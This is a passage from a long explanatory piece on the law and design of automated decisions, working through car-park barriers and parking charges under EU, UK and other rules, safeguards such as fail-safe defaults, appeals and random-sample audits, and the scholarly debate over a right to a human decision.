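Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. Individual Acts authorise officials to use computer programs for decisions, and typically treat the program's output as the official's own decision. Social security law has such a provision, but it did not make Robodebt lawful, because the scheme's calculation was unlawful whether or not a computer did it.

Without a provision that lets software decide, an automated output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that seemed to offer to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office then said that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. A majority of the Federal Court's judges agreed, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion.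 The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to the way agencies now make decisions.

While the government works on common rules for federal agencies, its bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, provides for automated "evaluative determinations". The phrase suggests decisions that require judgement, such as how much support someone needs. This would go well beyond the 2004 advice of the Administrative Review Council, which then advised the government on such matters. The council said that software was generally suitable for making decisions alone only if they involved no discretion.

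The Privacy Act's new disclosure duty tells people that an organisation uses software in its decisions, but does not give them a human review.

### Can the barrier decide alone?

Suppose a staff car park admits any car whose plate is on an allowlist. The plate is personal data because the operator can connect it to an employee. In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D apply only if the software makes a decision. If the ICO's draft is right that merely applying a human's rule is not a decision, the Articles don't apply to an allowlist, and the operator doesn't need to show that a refusal is trivial.

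The operator has a second argument, because waiting a few minutes for an attendant does not affect a person's legal rights and rarely affects their circumstances as seriously as losing a loan would. Either argument is enough to keep the barrier outside the special rules.

In the EU, an operator is safer arguing that a refusal has only a small effect than arguing that applying a preset rule is not a decision. Article 22 does not define a decision or exclude the application of a preset rule, and the Court of Justice read the word broadly in *SCHUFA*. Showing that the effect is small will normally be enough.

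A hospital car park is a harder case, because the same refusal could make one visitor walk 200 metres and another miss urgent treatment. The ICO advises organisations that cannot reliably tell such people apart to apply the safeguards to everyone. A patient who needs urgent treatment cannot wait until next week to contest a refusal, so in practice the operator would need a staffed intercom at the gate.

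If a person has set the rule to admit AB12 CDE, but the software reads that plate as AB12 CDF and keeps the barrier shut, the software has analysed personal data and reached a wrong conclusion. Neither set of rules makes clear whether this is a faulty application of the human's rule, like a card terminal misreading a card, or a decision by the software that this car is not the one on the list. For most drivers the answer makes no difference, because the refusal is too minor. In both places, the general duty to keep personal data accurate applies either way.

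### Excluding drivers by risk score

An operator with 40 car parks might score drivers on their past overstays, unpaid charges and disputes, and refuse anyone whose score is above a cut-off. This is a decision under the ICO's draft, because the system evaluates a person's history much as the lettings platform did. No human assesses the case, so the remaining question is how much the exclusion matters.

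If a driver's exclusion covers one shopping centre with other parking nearby, the effect is probably too small to count as significant. If it covers every car park near a station, and a nurse needs one of them to get to work, it could affect her employment, which is among the factors the ICO lists. The operator cannot tell from a number plate which drivers are in her position, so it should treat all exclusions as significant.

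In the UK, the operator could then go ahead if it had a legitimate interest that outweighed the effect on drivers and put the safeguards in place. It would have to tell the nurse that software had excluded her and give her a way to reach someone who could reverse the exclusion. If the score used Blue Badge records, which show that a driver or passenger is disabled, the operator would be using health data and would have to meet the stricter conditions, which few commercial operators could.

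In the EU, the operator would need one of the three exceptions. A law authorising the exclusion is unlikely to exist. Consent must be free, and a driver who has to accept scoring or stay outside has little choice. That leaves the contract exception, under which the operator could argue that it needs to assess drivers before agreeing to let them park. A regulator might answer that advance payment would protect the operator just as well, without scoring anyone. The Council's wording would not remove that objection, because the objection concerns whether the operator needs the assessment at all, not whether a human could carry it out.

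Buying the score from another company may not exempt the operator from the rules on automated decisions. If the operator refuses nearly everyone with a bad score, *SCHUFA* suggests that the scoring company has made an automated decision too. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a refused driver could ask for an explanation such as "two unpaid charges raised your score above the limit, and without them the barrier would have opened". Both are EU judgments made after 2020, so they do not bind UK courts, but the courts may take them into account. The ICO's draft could easily cover a score too, since it defines a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does.

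### Sending a charge automatically

Suppose a supermarket offers two hours' free parking. Its software matches two readings of a car's number plate, finds an overstay and posts a charge to the car's keeper without a clerk checking it.

The ICO's draft treats issuing a charge as having a legal effect, which clearly fits a fine from a public authority. A private operator could object that its letter only claims a debt, which arose when the driver broke the terms on the sign. But in England and Wales the letter can also help make the vehicle's keeper liable for someone else's parking, which is a strong reason to regard it as having a legal effect. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, an operator that does not know who was driving can recover an unpaid charge from the keeper if it has sent a notice that meets the Act's conditions and 28 days have passed.

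It is less certain whether the software has made a decision. The operator will say that a human set the two-hour limit and the software only applied it. But the comparison with payment cards is weaker here than at the barrier. A shop's terminal receives the card type directly, whereas the parking software has to infer from two photographs taken hours apart that a car stayed on the site. Double dipping shows that this inference can be wrong even when both photographs are accurate. The software analyses a person's data to reach a conclusion about their conduct, and that conclusion leads to a demand for money. A cautious operator should treat it as a decision, but the draft guidance does not settle the point and the final version may differ.

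If an automatic parking charge counts as a decision, UK data protection law still allows it, provided the operator supplies the safeguards. An existing appeals process could provide most of them, if the person who handles the appeal has the power to cancel the charge. The operator would also have to tell the vehicle's keeper about the automated decision, which a standard demand for payment may not do. Sending charges without a manual check would still breach the parking industry's own code. If a clerk properly assesses each charge before it is sent, the decision is human-approved and Articles 22A to 22D do not apply.

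The EU's rules are much less favourable to the operator. If the charge has a legal effect, the operator needs an exception, and the contract exception covers only a contract between the organisation and the person the decision affects. A driver who parks may have accepted the terms on the sign, but the software sends the charge to the car's keeper. If she had lent the car to her brother, she has neither accepted those terms nor given explicit consent. Unless a national law authorises such automatic charges, the operator probably needs a person to review each one before sending it.

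A country can pass a law allowing fully automated decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards, and this is the most natural legal basis for parking fines issued by a city. Where a fine is part of criminal enforcement, a separate EU directive on police data applies, with its own limits on automated decisions. Whether software may issue a fine alone can therefore depend on whether a company, a city or the police sends it, even when the photographs and the two-hour limit are the same.

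### The rules compared

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Trigger | When a human reviews the decision | Remedy for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with changes under discussion | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before, unless an exception applies; then usually afterwards, on request | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, and an explanation |
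| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force, with final guidance awaited | Much the same as in the EU | Afterwards, on request; before, if sensitive data is involved and no condition is met | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Canada's directive | In force for federal departments | An administrative decision that software makes or assists | Before, at levels III and IV | An explanation and the usual ways to challenge a government decision |
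| California's technology rules | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in listed areas | Before, if the person opts out; afterwards, if the business offers a human appeal instead | An opt-out or an appeal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027, with enforcement limited | Software that materially influences a consequential decision | After an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | A description of the software's role, correction of data and reconsideration |
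| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | A high-risk AI system | During use, usually without approving each output | Mainly an explanation of the system's role in some decisions |
| Australian federal law | General framework still in development | Depends on the Act that authorises the software | Depends on the Act | Usually the review or appeal available for that kind of decision |

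## What can replace a human check before each decision?

Several safeguards together can replace a human check before each decision if the person affected soon learns of a mistake and someone can correct it before it does much harm. A car park can let software control its barrier if the arm rises when the system fails and an attendant answers the intercom. Parking charges need more safeguards because many drivers pay charges they believe are wrong. An operator that relies on appeals to find its mistakes may miss most of them, so it should also check a random sample of its decisions.

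### When the barrier fails

A barrier's default state is what the arm does when the system loses power or cannot decide. Engineers call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power goes off and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. An operator can choose either default for a barrier, for example by fitting a spring that raises the arm.

Whether the arm should stay up or down during a power cut depends on the costs of the two mistakes. At the prices assumed earlier, a wrongful admission costs £5 and a wrongful refusal £15. If 95% of the drivers who arrive at a staff car park are entitled to enter, leaving the arm up costs an average of 25p per car and leaving it down costs £14.25, so it should go up. At an ambulance bay, where one badly parked car can block an emergency, neither default is safe, and the hospital needs somebody at the entrance until the power returns.

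An unreadable plate calls for more caution than a power cut, because drivers will learn to cover their plates if the barrier opens whenever the camera can't read one. The operator could instead ask the driver to press the intercom button, and open the barrier automatically only if nobody answers within a minute. A few people would take advantage of this, but letting them in would do little harm.

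A car park's exit barrier should open whenever there is any doubt about payment. If software keeps the barrier down because it cannot find a payment, a dispute over a few pounds can stop a driver from leaving, perhaps with a sick child in the car. The operator has a photograph of the number plate and can ask for the money later, after a clerk has checked the record, though it will lose some income from drivers it cannot trace.

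A default state helps only when the system detects that something is wrong. If the camera reads AB12 CDE as AB12 CDF with a high confidence score, the software treats the reading as normal and refuses the car. An open default also lets cars come and go unrecorded during a power outage, so two separate visits can look like one long stay, an error known as double dipping. The operator should therefore discard any apparent overstay that spans an outage.

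### Intercoms and overrides

A staffed intercom catches the confident misreads that a default state misses, because the driver can read out her registration. It doesn't catch wrongful admissions. It also fails drivers who are deaf or don't speak the attendant's language, unless the operator offers another way to get help. A persuasive stranger can also use it to talk his way in.

The intercom is useful only if someone answers. The 2022 parking code, since withdrawn, required signs to show how to contact the operator out of hours, but DLUHC allowed operators to use a recorded message except in an emergency. A recorded message may be enough for a driver with a question about a charge, but not for one stuck at a barrier.

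Operators can save money by having one attendant answer calls from many sites. If she covers 20 car parks and each produces one two-minute call an hour, she spends 40 minutes of each hour talking. If a faulty software update causes ten calls an hour at every site, she faces 400 minutes of calls an hour, which would need at least seven people. The intercom works well for isolated mistakes but not when every barrier fails at once, so the barriers' default state must work without it.

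A manual override lets an attendant raise the arm whatever the software has decided. It should work without the network, because a network fault is one of the most likely reasons to need it. The attendant also needs permission to use it, which the assessors in Australia's aged-care system lacked. She may let in friends if nobody ever reviews her overrides, but having to explain each one to a manager may lead her to leave entitled drivers waiting.

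The operator can use a log of overrides to find out which plates the camera misreads. But opening the gate for one driver doesn't help the next one with a muddy plate, so the attendant also needs a control that turns off the software and leaves the arm up until an engineer arrives.

### Notice, reasons and delay

UK law now lets most organisations have a person check a significant decision after it is made instead of before. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, argues that human involvement will remain important for later review but is not always needed in making the decision. For later review to work, the affected person has to know that there is a decision to review.

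Notifying people of a decision lets them catch mistakes that the organisation cannot recognise. A car's keeper who was abroad with it on the day of an alleged overstay knows that the charge is wrong. But notices often don't reach people. John, the holidaymaker whose plate a car park camera recorded as he drove past, found his charges more than a year later and only by chance. A letter sent to an old address or an unused online account is unlikely to be read.

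A notice is more useful if it gives specific reasons. A driver who is told "We read your plate as AB12 CDF, which is not on the list" can quickly spot a misread, whereas "Your vehicle was not authorised" gives her nothing to check. For a charge, the operator can send both photographs, the times and the payments it searched for. Which?'s *Car sharks*, a 2022 investigation of private parking, describes how Mike Gore, a driver from York, received a charge after he had paid to park at a shopping centre in Hull. The operator rejected his first appeal and told him he hadn't paid. He was about to pay £100 when he found the £3 payment in his bank records. The operator cancelled the charge about a week after he sent a picture of the payment and appealed to POPLA, the independent appeals service.

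His case also shows the limits of giving reasons. The operator's explanation was clear but false, and he could disprove it only because his bank had kept a record. If he had paid in cash and thrown away the receipt, he might have lost.

A delay between the notice and the harm gives people time to respond. A parking operator could write to the keeper, "Our cameras suggest that you overstayed. If this is wrong, tell us within 14 days", and issue the charge only afterwards. The operator loses little by waiting two weeks. A platform that suspects a driver of cheating customers risks more by waiting, because he may go on cheating in the meantime. If a bank gave a suspected fraudster two weeks' notice of a freeze, he could empty the account before it took effect.

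A delay is much less useful if the organisation treats silence as an admission, as Michigan did with MiDAS. A longer deadline would have helped claimants who read the questionnaire late, but not those who never saw it. An organisation can have someone look at every case without a reply, or at least check that the letter arrived.

### Limits on refusals and charges

Software can count its own refusals and alert a person when there are too many. Suppose a barrier normally refuses two cars an hour. If the refusals are independent, eight or more in a given hour will happen by chance about once in 900 hours, so an alarm at the eighth refusal would rarely be false. If someone knocks the camera and the barrier starts refusing half of the 60 cars that arrive each hour, the alarm goes off after about 16 minutes. The arm could then stay up until the attendant has looked.

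This kind of limit catches sudden faults. It misses a fault present since the camera was installed, because the normal rate already includes the errors it causes. It also misses infrequent mistakes, such as one double dip a week at a railway station.

A limit on charges against the same plate would catch some of these. If a clerk had to investigate whenever a car received a second charge within three months, she would have looked into Eric Lytra's case, in which another driver had copied his plate, long before his ninth charge. But many repeat charges are deserved. The International Parking Community, one of the industry's two trade bodies, told Which? that a third of charges go to drivers with at least three previous offences. The clerk would need enough time to tell drivers whose plates had been copied from persistent offenders, and a wrongly charged driver would still have to deal with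 the first charge alone.

The person who responds to the alarm must also be able to stop the system. A limit on the number of Robodebt letters would have forced someone to investigate when the number rose sharply. But unless that person could also question income averaging, the letters would soon have resumed.

### Reversing every similar case

If an operator finds a mistake, it should look for others with the same cause. In John's case, these would have been charges against any car that the same camera had recorded on the access road, including his son's. The operator should then cancel the charges and refund anyone who has paid, without waiting to be asked.

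To find every affected driver, the operator needs records of which camera took each picture, which version of the software read it and what confidence threshold was in force. Data protection law limits how long an operator may keep photographs, so the operator may have to keep a simpler record of each decision after deleting the images.

Sometimes the operator cannot tell from its records which charges were wrong. Suppose a camera missed an unknown number of exits in March, and the operator has 200 charges that could be either overstays or double dips. At the prices used earlier, a wrongful charge costs £50 and dropping a rightful one costs £30. Cancelling all 200 is cheaper than keeping them all if more than 37.5% are wrong. If the operator can check each charge reliably for £2, it should usually do that instead.

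Mass reversal can help people who would never have appealed. It does not correct one-off errors, and it cannot begin until somebody has found the first mistake and recognised that the same cause affected other decisions.

### Grace periods and typing errors

An operator can prevent some wrongful charges by building a margin into the rule. If a supermarket allows two hours and the cameras record two hours and eight minutes, the driver may have spent the extra time queuing for the exit. With a ten-minute grace period, the software sends no charge and the driver has nothing to explain. The margin would not help a driver whose two visits were recorded as one 24-hour stay, an error known as double dipping.

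The rules on these margins are changing. After the government withdrew its code in June 2022, the two trade bodies introduced a joint code in October 2024. Dunham writes in *Private parking's new rules explained* that the joint code includes a ten-minute grace period and that existing operators have until the end of 2026 to comply in full. The government's replacement code, which it laid before Parliament on 20 October 2026, would also guarantee drivers five minutes to decide whether to park.

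Parliament has 40 days to consider the new code. If neither House objects, the government can issue it, and it takes effect 21 days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Private Parking Firms Could Lose DVLA Access for Breaking New Rules*. The earliest it could take effect is therefore about 20 December. Until then, the industry's own code applies.

Typing errors get less protection than late exits because drivers have to appeal. Under a British Parking Association (BPA) rule from 2020, operators had to cancel a charge if the driver had entered one wrong letter or number. But they had to do so only once the driver appealed, as Little explained in *Drivers who enter the wrong number plate when parking* (2020). The new code would cap the charge at £20 on appeal if a driver entered the wrong vehicle's registration or forgot to display a permit, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and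 Local Government's *PM puts the brakes on rip-off parking charges and car scams* (2026).

The cap would have helped Andrew, another driver in the 2022 investigation. His wife had selected the wrong car in a parking app, which listed that car first by default. The operator rejected their appeal, and they paid £60 to avoid the trouble of going further. Under the new code, a driver who makes the same mistake but doesn't appeal could still pay £60, three times as much as one who does. For some of these errors, software could do better than the cap by correcting them before anyone sends a letter. If it finds a payment for AB12 CDF but none for AB12 CDE, and no car with the first plate was on the site, it can match the payment to the second plate.

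### Who has to prove what?

A private parking operator that takes a driver to court has to prove that she probably owes the money. Combe (2026) explains in *The Private Parking Code of Practice, and the Scots law around parking* that a charge on private land in Scotland rests on a contract, which a driver can accept by parking where signs make the terms clear. If the signs were inadequate, the operator may struggle to enforce the charge. Combe says that whether to ignore a charge depends on the driver's attitude to risk, because the operator may or may not sue.

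Before a case reaches court, the driver supplies most of the proof, as James Aitchison did with his phone's location data. The new code keeps this arrangement. It will require operators to cancel a charge after, for example, a medical emergency or a breakdown, but only if the driver can provide evidence.

It is reasonable to ask drivers to prove some things, such as a medical emergency, because only the driver has the evidence and accepting every claim without proof would encourage false ones. But if a driver says the camera missed an exit and recorded her two visits as one long stay, she may have no proof. The operator could check in a few minutes by searching the camera's maintenance log and its other readings from that day, which only the operator has. It would be fairer to require the operator to rule out a missed exit before the driver has to prove anything.

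A car's keeper has an easier task if she was not driving. In England, a private parking company must cancel the charge against her if she gives it the driver's full name and address, according to Citizens Advice's *Appealing against a parking ticket when someone else was driving*. The company can then pursue the driver. She remains responsible for a council penalty even if she had lent the car to someone else. If another car has a copy of her plate, she isn't responsible for either kind of ticket, but she may learn of the copy only when the ticket arrives. Citizens Advice tells her to appeal and to report the cloning to the police and the DVLA.

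### How many drivers appeal and win?

POPLA handles appeals against charges by BPA members after the operator has rejected the driver's first appeal. It received 107,202 appeals in the year to October 2025, the first time the number had passed 100,000, according to This is The Coast's *Key parking fine rules clarified by appeals body*. It dealt with 92,098 the year before (POPLA, 2025). The table compares the latest figures with those of London Tribunals, which hears appeals against penalties from London's public authorities.

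| Outcome | POPLA, year to October 2025 | London Tribunals, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled because the other side did not contest the appeal | 39,522 (37%) | 11,105 (26%) |
| Contested, and the driver won | 14,578 (14%) | 8,520 (20%) |
| Contested, and the driver lost | 53,102 (50%) | 23,569 (55%) |

Drivers won about half of the appeals to POPLA, but in nearly three-quarters of those wins the operator gave up. When an operator contested the case, the driver won only 22% of the time, compared with 27% in London. An operator that gives up has already rejected the driver's appeal once. It may have seen new evidence, as in Mike Gore's case, or decided that a £100 charge was not worth the work of defending. Either way, the first review did not reliably show whether the operator would stand by the charge.

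Drivers charged by IPC members have to use a different body, the Independent Appeals Service (IAS), whose record is much harder to assess. Its 2024 report did not include the number of appeals it had allowed, according to The Independent. In 2021/22, the last year for which the IAS published the figure, it found for the operator in 94% of cases. Which? reported in 2022 that 24% of appeals to the IAS went in the motorist's favour. The figures may differ because they cover different years or because abandoned cases were counted differently.

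The RAC has also complained that the trade bodies do not publish how many charges their members cancel after a complaint. The new code will require operators to give the government data on charges and appeals, which an independent board will examine. The government will start setting up the board only once the code is in force. The RAC also wanted a single independent appeals body to replace the two that the industry runs, according to Business Motoring's *Government outlines plans to stop unfair car parking charges*, but the government has not included one.

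### Why many drivers don't appeal

In the 2022 survey by Which?, 78% of members who had received a private parking charge in the previous two years thought it was unfair. Of those, 40% did not contest it, so about 31% of all the members charged accepted a charge they thought was unfair. Some of them may have been wrong about the rules, and Which? members may be more willing to complain than other drivers.

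A newer Which? survey, published in October 2026, found that 18% of drivers had received a parking fine in the past year and that 65% of those fined considered the amount unreasonable, according to IBTimes UK. These results do not update the 40% figure, because the survey included council fines and because someone can think £100 is too much while accepting that she broke the rules.

In 2022, members who did not appeal mainly said that they did not expect to win or that they wanted the discount for paying early, usually 40%. The discount can make it sensible to pay even a wrongful charge. Suppose a driver can pay £60 now or appeal, and will owe £100 if she loses. If she has a 50% chance of winning, an appeal costs her £50 on average. That saves her £10, which is little return for an evening of searching through receipts and bank statements. If her chance is below 40%, an appeal costs more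 on average than paying now, even without counting her time.

A driver usually cannot pay a parking charge first and appeal later, because operators treat payment as an admission that she owes the money. A simple remedy is to keep the discount open until she has the result of her appeal. In 2022 the IPC gave drivers another two weeks at the lower price if they had appealed to the operator within 14 days. The BPA did not require this, though it told Which? that operators would honour the lower price in most cases. Neither arrangement would preserve the discount for a driver who wanted to take her appeal on to the independent service.

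### What appeals leave out

Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people and 500 of the refusals are wrong. If one wronged person in ten appeals and wins, the operator upholds 50 appeals. Counting only successful appeals gives an error rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 5%.

The operator can't correct the figure unless it knows how many wronged people stayed silent. The same 50 successful appeals could come from very different systems:

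| Wrongful refusals out of 10,000 | Wronged people who appeal and win | Successful appeals | Apparent error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All of them | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | One in ten | 50 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | One in 100 | 50 | 0.5% | 50% |

An operator can also lower the apparent rate by making appeals harder. If a longer form deters half of the people who would have won, successful appeals fall to 25 and the apparent rate to 0.25%, although the software makes as many mistakes as before. A clearer form would raise the apparent rate and make an honest operator look worse.

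In POPLA's *Over 100,000 Motorists Appeal Private Parking Charges* (2026), Alison Tooze, policy chief of the British Parking Association, said that only 0.64% of charges reached POPLA, the appeals service, and that about half of those were cancelled, or 0.32% of all charges. She said this helped to show that operators' existing processes were effective.

The 0.32% leaves out every charge that an operator cancelled at the first stage, about 11% of the total in 2022, and everyone who paid a wrongful charge. It may be too low even as a measure of appeals. If 107,202 appeals are 0.64% of charges, there were about 16.8 million charges, which is close to the government's total for the private sector. That total includes charges by IPC members, and drivers cannot appeal those to POPLA.

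Appeals still reveal problems that checking the photographs would miss. POPLA reports that unclear signs and payment difficulties are among the most common issues, and neither would show up in a picture of a number plate. An operator should read its appeals to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes, but it needs another method to find out how many.

### Checking a random sample

An operator can estimate its error rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained about them. In the example with 500 wrongful refusals out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 mistakes, and the operator could conclude that the true rate was probably between about 3% and 8%. At £2 a case, reviewing the sample would cost £600, compared with £20,000 for every refusal.

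Even if the sample contains no mistakes, the error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, each decision would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A sample with no mistakes would therefore be unlikely at a rate of 1% and even less likely at a higher rate. At 5%, it would happen about once in five million samples.

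If a random sample of *n* decisions contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A sample of 30 with no errors shows only that the rate is probably below 10%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the operator would need a sample of 3,000 with no errors.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. If she sees only the two photographs, she will approve a double dip just as the clerk did. If she notices half of all errors, a clean sample of 300 shows that the rate of errors she can notice is below 1%, so the true rate could be almost 2%. She needs more time and more records than the clerk had, and for some cases she should contact the driver.

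A sample can also miss a fault at a single site. Suppose an operator runs 40 car parks of equal size, and at one of them a bad camera makes 20% of charges wrong. If the others make no mistakes, the overall error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 charges has a 22% chance of containing no errors. The operator should take extra samples wherever it has installed a new camera or changed the software. It should also sample admissions and refusals separately, because one group may be far larger than the other.

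The results can show whether human review of every decision is worth the cost. At the earlier prices for parking charges, where a check costs £2 and the clerk errs one time in ten, checking every charge pays for itself only if more than about 10% of the software's charges are wrong. An operator that finds 15 errors in 300 charges (5%) would do better to fix their cause, while one that finds 60 (20%) should have a clerk check every charge until it fixes the fault. The parking industry's code requires a manual check in both cases.

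### When is a later review soon enough?

A later review is soon enough if it comes before the person has lost anything that the organisation cannot give back. A driver refused entry to a staff car park loses a few minutes while the attendant answers the intercom, so the software can refuse her without a human checking first. An operator that sends a wrongful charge can cancel it weeks later with little harm done, provided it does not demand payment or add debt recovery fees while the driver is appealing. It still has to check a sample of charges and refund the wrongful ones, to protect people who pay without complaining.

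A frozen bank account leaves much less time for review. If the customer's rent is due on Friday, a review on Thursday may prevent lasting harm, but one on Monday comes too late for her to pay on time. The bank should finish its review before the customer's next essential payment is due, and let her buy food in the meantime. If it cannot tell when her bills are due, it should review the freeze within hours.

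For some decisions, a later review comes too late. An appeal cannot help a patient whom a barrier kept from urgent treatment, or give an older person back months of missed care. The hospital can avoid this problem by setting its barrier to open in unclear cases. Unless the agency that funds the older person's care is willing to pay for support while it decides, it has no similar default, so someone with the power to change the funding level needs to assess the case before the decision takes effect.

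## Should some decisions stay with people even if software is accurate?

A decision should stay with a person if it depends on a moral judgement, such as whether a frightened parent deserves a penalty. Accurate software can make most other decisions first, as long as the person affected can reach someone who can make an exception. Legal scholars disagree about how much further the law should go. Some defend a right to a human decision, while others think a right to good software would protect people better.

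Accurate software applies its rule correctly, but the rule can be wrong for a particular person. A barrier that never misreads a number plate might still turn away a driver who ought to get in, and a better camera would not prevent this.

The most systematic treatment of the question is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq looks at government decisions that give people benefits or impose burdens on them, such as welfare and bail, and concludes that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision.

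### Circumstances nobody foresaw

Rules can fail in cases that their authors never imagined. The argument runs:

1. The author of a rule can provide only for circumstances she thinks of.
2. Some cases depend on circumstances she did not think of.
3. A person can recognise such a case and depart from the rule, but software that applies the rule cannot.
4. A person should therefore make the decision, or at least be able to change it.

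Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that general laws sometimes go wrong in particular cases, and that the remedy is to decide as the lawmaker would have if present. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process gives people notice of many serious decisions and some kind of hearing, where they can raise facts that officials have missed.

Huq's main example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody noticed the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case strongly supports letting people reach an official, but the software had made a factual error, so more accurate software might have helped her just as well.

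Huq has several objections to giving everyone in Taylor's position a human decision. He expects who appeals to depend more on wealth, knowledge and social class than on the strength of the case. Some people who appeal will lie, and officials cannot always tell. If the law lists the facts that count, an official should not consider others. And if the software lacks a relevant fact, Huq would rather add it for everyone than correct one case at a time.

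The objection about fixed lists depends on the list being right, and a person with an unforeseen problem disputes that. Adding the missing fact to the list for everyone is a good remedy, but it may take months, and she needs an answer now. Huq's worry about who appeals is harder to answer, since many drivers already pay parking charges they think are unfair.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends automated government. But in *A Right to a Better Decision*, his review of Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, he concedes that software may not outperform people in one-of-a-kind circumstances.

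### When a fair penalty is too harsh

Suppose a driver overstays a parking limit by 40 minutes because she has just had bad news from her doctor. The cameras timed her correctly, the limit is reasonable, and she owes the charge, but a clerk who reads her letter might still let her off.

The argument from mercy has two premises: that a penalty can be correct under the rule but still too harsh for the person who has to pay it, and that mercy means choosing to reduce the penalty out of compassion. Software that cancels charges on a fixed list of grounds only applies a longer rule. If both premises are true, only a person can show mercy, so a person should have the power to reduce penalties.

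Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who want to replace flawed human judgement with machines overlook them. Virginia Eubanks, who has written about automated welfare systems, makes a related case for keeping human empathy in public services.

Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so mercy cannot be the basis of a right. This shows only that the driver cannot demand that the clerk cancel her charge. She can still reasonably ask that someone who can cancel it reads her letter. Huq also warns that giving officials more room for empathy gives them more room for bias, which is harder to correct when it is spread across many individual judgements. This reply is stronger, because a clerk may feel more compassion for drivers who write well or remind him of himself.

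### Being heard

People often want to explain themselves even when it won't change the result, and several legal scholars think people are owed that chance. Jerry Mashaw wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the opportunity denies their self-worth. T.R.S. Allan holds that citizens exercise moral responsibility when they take part in a legal process, and that the law's claim to their allegiance depends on it. Lawrence Solum argues that the value of taking part goes beyond its effect on accuracy or cost.

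This argument needs three premises to establish a right to a human decision: first, that people deserve respect as responsible adults who can account for what they did; second, that this respect requires someone capable of understanding their account to consider it; and third, that software cannot understand it in the relevant sense. The conclusion is that a human should hear their account, even if the outcome stays the same.

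Huq doubts that human deciders are so respectful. An overworked official may judge an applicant in minutes, air her failings in public or dislike her. He suggests a machine, which does not judge people in that way, might sometimes be better for their dignity. He also suspects that the wish for a human listener is partly a habit that later generations may not share. But he admits he may not have a complete answer to Allan, because that would require a full theory of what makes a state legitimate.

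Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone. A disabled driver who has to explain her condition through an intercom while a queue of people listens might well prefer a machine, while another driver might feel insulted that nobody will talk to her. The argument from dignity is therefore a better case for letting people choose to speak to someone than for requiring a person to decide every case. It also allows that conversation to happen after the software decides, unless the harm will be irreversible by then.

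Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, takes this concern more seriously than Huq does. He thinks automated government could be more accurate and more accountable but might lack empathy. Agencies would need to make sure that people could still talk to an official who would hear them out and acknowledge their troubles.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If an official refuses someone a benefit, the applicant can ask him why, and his superiors can discipline him if he had no good reason. The argument from accountability is that anyone with power over others should be able to justify using it and face consequences for misusing it. On this view, a person should hold the power because software can do neither.

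Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give public agencies great power because they expect expert and quick responses to changing conditions. They conclude that an agency weakens its claim to that power when it hands its judgement to software it does not understand. According to an article on The Living Library, some American systems from the early 2000s kept no audit trail, so no one could review the facts and law behind their decisions.

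Coglianese answers that people still design, test and audit the software, and can be held accountable for it. He adds that software follows the legislature's instructions more closely than thousands of officials with their own habits would. He compares it to the thermometer an official uses when penalising a food business for storing food too warm. The official has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works.

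The comparison works for a number plate reader because everyone agrees on the right reading. It is much less convincing for a tool like Australia's aged-care algorithm, which weighs one need against another. People decided how much weight to give each need, and accuracy tests cannot justify that judgement.

Coglianese is right that a person can answer for a decision without having made it. A car park manager who sets the rule, sees the complaints and can change the software is more accountable than a clerk who approves 400 charges a day under orders. But the driver must be able to identify the manager, and the operator must keep records that show what happened.

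### Are human decisions fairer?

Opponents of reserving decisions for people argue that if software makes fewer mistakes than people using their own discretion, and treats similar people more alike, giving the decision back to a person means accepting avoidable harm to others. Coglianese gives the example of the US Veterans Administration, which adopted an algorithm because it predicted which veterans were at high risk of suicide better than experienced psychiatrists did.

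Huq's main evidence comes from criminal sentencing. American federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm, turning facts about the crime and the offender into a range of sentences. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. One later study found that differences between judges had doubled, so that a defendant could get six months longer by being assigned to a harsh judge. Another found that racial disparities had grown, even after accounting for differences between the offenders and their crimes. Huq also cites two studies in which probation officers made a risk assessment less accurate by overruling it.

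These findings seriously challenge the assumption that discretion makes decisions fairer. They do not show that the old sentences were just, since a rule can be consistently too harsh. Some of the new variation may also reflect real differences between defendants that the guidelines left out, although Huq doubts this. Solove and Matsumi object to this kind of argument in general, because people's bad decisions do not show that machines decide well.

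Huq acknowledges that software can learn bias from past human decisions. But he argues that an agency can correct one program for everybody, whereas it would have to retrain officials one by one. That advantage exists only if somebody looks for the bias and has the power to fix it.

### The cost of waiting

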